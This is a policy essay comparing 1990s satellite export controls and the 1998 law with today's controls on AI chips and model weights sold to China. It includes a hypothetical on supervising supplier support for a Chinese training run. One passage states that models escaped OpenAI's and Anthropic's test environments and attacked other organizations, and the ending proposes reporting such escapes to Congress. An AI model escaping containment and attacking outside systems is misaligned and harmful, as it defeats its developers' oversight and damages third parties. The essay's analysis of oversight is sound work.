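The difference narrowed in the late 1990s, when presidents approved more satellites for China's own use. Chinasat-8, for example, would have stayed under Chinese control for its whole working life. These sales are a better basis for comparison with chips than the Loral review, which gets far more attention. Section 1515 of the 1998 act required the president to tell Congress what each satellite could do and who would use it, and the same questions apply to a shipment of H200s.

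Frontier developers are in a third position because they mostly want to keep their main asset away from China. Loral had a commercial reason to make the Chinese rocket work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no commercial reason to let a rival copy their weights. A developer may still spend too little on protection, since a theft also harms people outside the company. Satellites are a poor guide to this problem because the owner of a stolen satellite would notice it was gone. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, but the developer still has it too and may not know about the theft.

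Export licensing is also poorly suited to model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its first control on exports of weights, as part of a rule that also capped chip sales and that the Trump administration later withdrew. Licensing can govern a developer that deliberately sends its weights to a data center abroad, but it can't prevent theft, and the rule did not cover weights that developers had chosen to publish.

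### Lewis's argument against controls

James Lewis argues that satellite controls damaged American companies and that China "simply moved on." He had made a version of this case long before the dispute over AI chips, in a report for a CSIS commission on satellites. In *H200*, a republished CEPA essay, he draws the lesson that the United States should "capture the market."

He is right that American satellite makers lost business, though the rules probably account for only part of the ten-point fall in their share of large satellites. His claim about China is harder to test, because China had other sources of help. Kevin Pollpeter (2023) told a commission that advises Congress on China that Russian know-how had been instrumental in China's progress in space and missiles. Pollpeter thought long-term planning, ample funding and better management had mattered just as much.

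Pollpeter's testimony supports Lewis's view that American controls could not stop China, but one of its reasons, Russian help, does not apply to chips. No comparable country will teach China to make advanced chips. American, Dutch and Japanese companies supply the most important machines for making them, and their governments can coordinate restrictions. CSET concluded from the satellite history that controls work better when the supply chain is concentrated in a few countries, and chips fit that description better than satellites did.

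Lewis also concedes that China used the launches of American satellites to improve its rockets. If so, the looser rules did some harm to security, and the record is not only evidence that strict rules failed. He counts the American inspections as a benefit, but he does not try to weigh it against the harm.

Some of Lewis's other examples are closer to AI. In the 1990s the government limited exports of computers above a performance threshold. Buyers got around it by combining weaker machines, and the threshold soon fell behind as ordinary chips improved. The Commerce Department had similar trouble after 2022, when Nvidia designed chips to fit just under its limits. His case against encryption controls is less relevant, because foreign programmers could write competing software without expensive factories.

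Industry makes a version of his argument. In May 2025 Huang said that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to advance faster, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) contains a similar forecast from outside the industry. Feith's figures suggest the opposite for now, since he expects Huawei to fall further behind. But the satellite case suggests caution about judging controls over a short period, because European manufacturers introduced their three new satellite models over the several years after 1999, and the chip controls are only four years old.

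Lewis's advice to "capture the market" also depends on China letting American companies do so. In the 1990s China wanted American launch customers and American satellites. Now Chinese officials discourage companies from buying even the chips that Washington allows.

### The Cold War precedent

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, professors of government at Dartmouth College, draw their lessons from CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated allied export controls from 1949 to 1994. They warn that controls tend to expand, that goods leak through them, and that enforcing them causes quarrels with allies.

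The 1998 satellite law is a good example of how export controls expand. Congress wanted to stop American engineers from helping China with rockets and ended up requiring licenses for bolts sold to the Netherlands. Chip controls grew in a similar way between 2022 and 2024, as the Commerce Department closed loopholes, then added chipmaking tools, software and memory. Lind and Mastanduno expected the second Trump administration to extend them further. It did so for a few months, then allowed sales of the H20 and H200 chips as part of its dealings with Beijing. That reversal supports their observation that governments weaken controls by using them in negotiations more than it supports the idea that controls grow steadily.

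They also cite the fall in the American share of the world satellite market, from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, as evidence that controls drive foreign customers away. Those figures appear to measure revenue, which overstates the effect. The ITAR-free satellite is better evidence. Foreign chip companies have the same incentive to avoid American rules, but doing without American technology is harder for them because nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools.

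Scholars disagree about whether CoCom worked. A Defense Department official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that the system worked "for all intents and purposes," despite extensive smuggling. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful and think the Soviet economy's inability to use what it obtained mattered more than the controls. They argue that CoCom operated in favorable conditions, whereas the United States now faces a rival that trades heavily with American allies and learns quickly.

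Even if export controls can only delay China, a delay may matter more in AI than it did in satellites. A communications satellite lasts well over a decade, so a country that gets one two years late has lost little. AI developers replace their best models several times a year. Two years without the best chips could keep Chinese developers behind through several generations of models, provided that the controls reduce the total computing power those developers can obtain.

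China's ability to absorb technology is also a reason to guard know-how more closely. If its engineers can build on what they are taught, useful advice harms the United States more than it did when the Soviet Union was the customer. Lind and Mastanduno's evidence therefore weakens the case for long lists of controlled products and strengthens the case for controlling expert help, if officials can find a workable way.

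### Do only scandals close the gaps?

Advocates of tighter controls see the Nvidia affair as a chance to fix rules that commercial pressure has weakened. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. Opponents of tighter controls include Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who wants the defense bill to pass without harming the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

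The 1998 law and this year's bills support the view that scandals lead the government to close gaps in its export rules, but it has also closed gaps without a scandal. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank IFP, had called for an immediate block on shipments and estimated that the H20 outperformed the banned H100 by 20 percent at running trained models. The department reversed the H20 restriction within months, after Huang had lobbied the president. Pressure from companies therefore better explains why gaps reopen than why they close.

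Scandals often fail to produce a response, too. Galeev and Sastry describe two large smuggling cases, from 1977 to 1980 and in 1983, that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design but led to no strong American reaction. Washington did punish Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg for selling the Soviets restricted machine tools that made their submarines quieter, partly because it was already worried about Japanese competition. The suppliers had also updated and fine-tuned the software at Soviet facilities. Similarly, the satellite affair got its political force from Republican hostility to Clinton as well as from the transfers.

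Laws that follow a scandal may also miss its cause. The 1998 act moved satellite licensing to the State Department, but Loral had already needed a State Department license for its review. This year's bills seem to fit their scandal better. Chips sold to a company in Singapore allegedly reached China, and the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement addresses that problem directly. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom failed most often at tracking, and that effective enforcement depends on it. But as Faisal describes them, none of the three bills would cover an engineer who helps a Chinese customer train a model.

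### Applying the 1998 safeguards to a failed training run

The 1998 act requires a State Department license for launch failure reviews, Defense Department monitors at technical meetings, and notice to Congress of each license. A hypothetical example shows how these safeguards might apply to AI.

Suppose a Chinese company has bought 2,000 H200s under a Commerce Department license and is training a language model on them. On the ninth day the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, suddenly jumps. The company restarts from a saved copy, and the loss jumps again. It calls the supplier, whose engineers study the logs for a week and find two problems. One chip is making arithmetic errors without reporting them, and the company replaces it. The company's software also divides the work badly, so the chips spend half their time waiting for data from each other. The engineers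 suggest a better arrangement, which raises the time the chips spend on useful work from 50 to 65 percent.

Replacing the faulty chip gives the customer only what it was licensed to buy. The better arrangement raises the useful computing rate of its 2,000 chips from 50% to 65%, which is equivalent to adding 600 chips at the old rate. The January 2026 rule limits how many H200s Nvidia can ship to China, but this gain would not count towards the limit.

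A rule modeled on the 1998 act would require government approval before engineers could help investigate a failure. Chinese rockets carrying American satellites exploded three times in just over three years, so officials could have examined each review in detail. AI training runs fail far more often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day, while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. The State Department often took two or three months over satellite licenses that needed other agencies' advice, and no customer would leave its chips idle that long.

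The government could instead approve a support agreement in advance, as the State Department does for defense services. It might allow the supplier to find and replace faulty chips but forbid it to improve the customer's training software. The two jobs overlap, because the supplier's engineers have to examine the customer's software and logs to find out whether a chip is to blame. If an engineer asks whether the customer has checked how long its chips wait for data, the customer could learn where to look from the question alone. Loral's reviewers gave similar help in 1996 when they suggested that China test a part it had already ruled out.

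Requiring frontier developers to get a license for failure reviews could do harm. The models that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments attacked other organizations, some of which may have had foreign staff or offices. Those organizations needed technical details quickly to repair their systems. A security flaw remains open until someone fixes it, whereas a launch explosion is over by the time engineers investigate it. Developers should therefore have standing permission to share what victims need.

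With AI, a monitor of the supplier's contact with the customer would have to follow messages, shared files and video calls. Monitoring could work better than it did with satellites if the law required the supplier to provide all support through a recorded channel. No monitor attended Loral's review, so investigators later had to rely on documents and memories. With a complete record, officials could check a sample of conversations afterwards instead of attending them all.

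The government would still need monitors who understood large training runs well enough to recognize valuable advice, and AI companies pay such people very well. Exporters pay for satellite monitors, and chip makers could be required to pay for these. But a monitor wouldn't see the help if the supplier's engineers put an improvement into a public software library for the customer to download, or if the customer gave its logs to an AI model and asked what was wrong.

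The customer might also rent its chips from a cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia, and the supplier's engineers might then know only the cloud company. Satellite rules exempt launches in NATO countries and other major allies, and a similar exemption for AI would leave this route open. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in February 2026 that Washington had sent mixed signals about how far it would try to control what happens after shipment. Monitoring technical support would require Washington to settle that question.

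The nearest equivalent to a satellite monitor at frontier AI developers is an outside evaluator such as METR. The law requires satellite monitors to be present, whereas METR worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission. An official monitor with a legal right of access would be a stronger safeguard than the auditors the companies have promised to hire, but might also create a new way for weights or research secrets to leak.

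In the example, Congress would learn from a notice that the supplier had permission to support a particular Chinese customer, but not that the customer's chips had become much more productive, unless the law also required a report on the work done. The notice would help most if it came before the support started and described the kind of help allowed. A list of supported customers would also give members a reason to ask questions before the press did.

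A notice to Congress prompts good questions only if someone recognizes the risk. A notice naming DeepSeek in 2024 would probably have passed without comment, since the company's possible military ties were not yet public. Nvidia says the government had never told it that it needed a license to sell to Megaspeed. If so, a notice requirement tied to licenses would not have alerted Congress to those sales.

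Frontier developers would rarely trigger such a notice, because they rarely have reason to seek an export license for their weights. A useful equivalent would be a duty, broader than California's, to tell Congress confidentially about any theft of weights or any model's escape from a test environment, even if no one was hurt.
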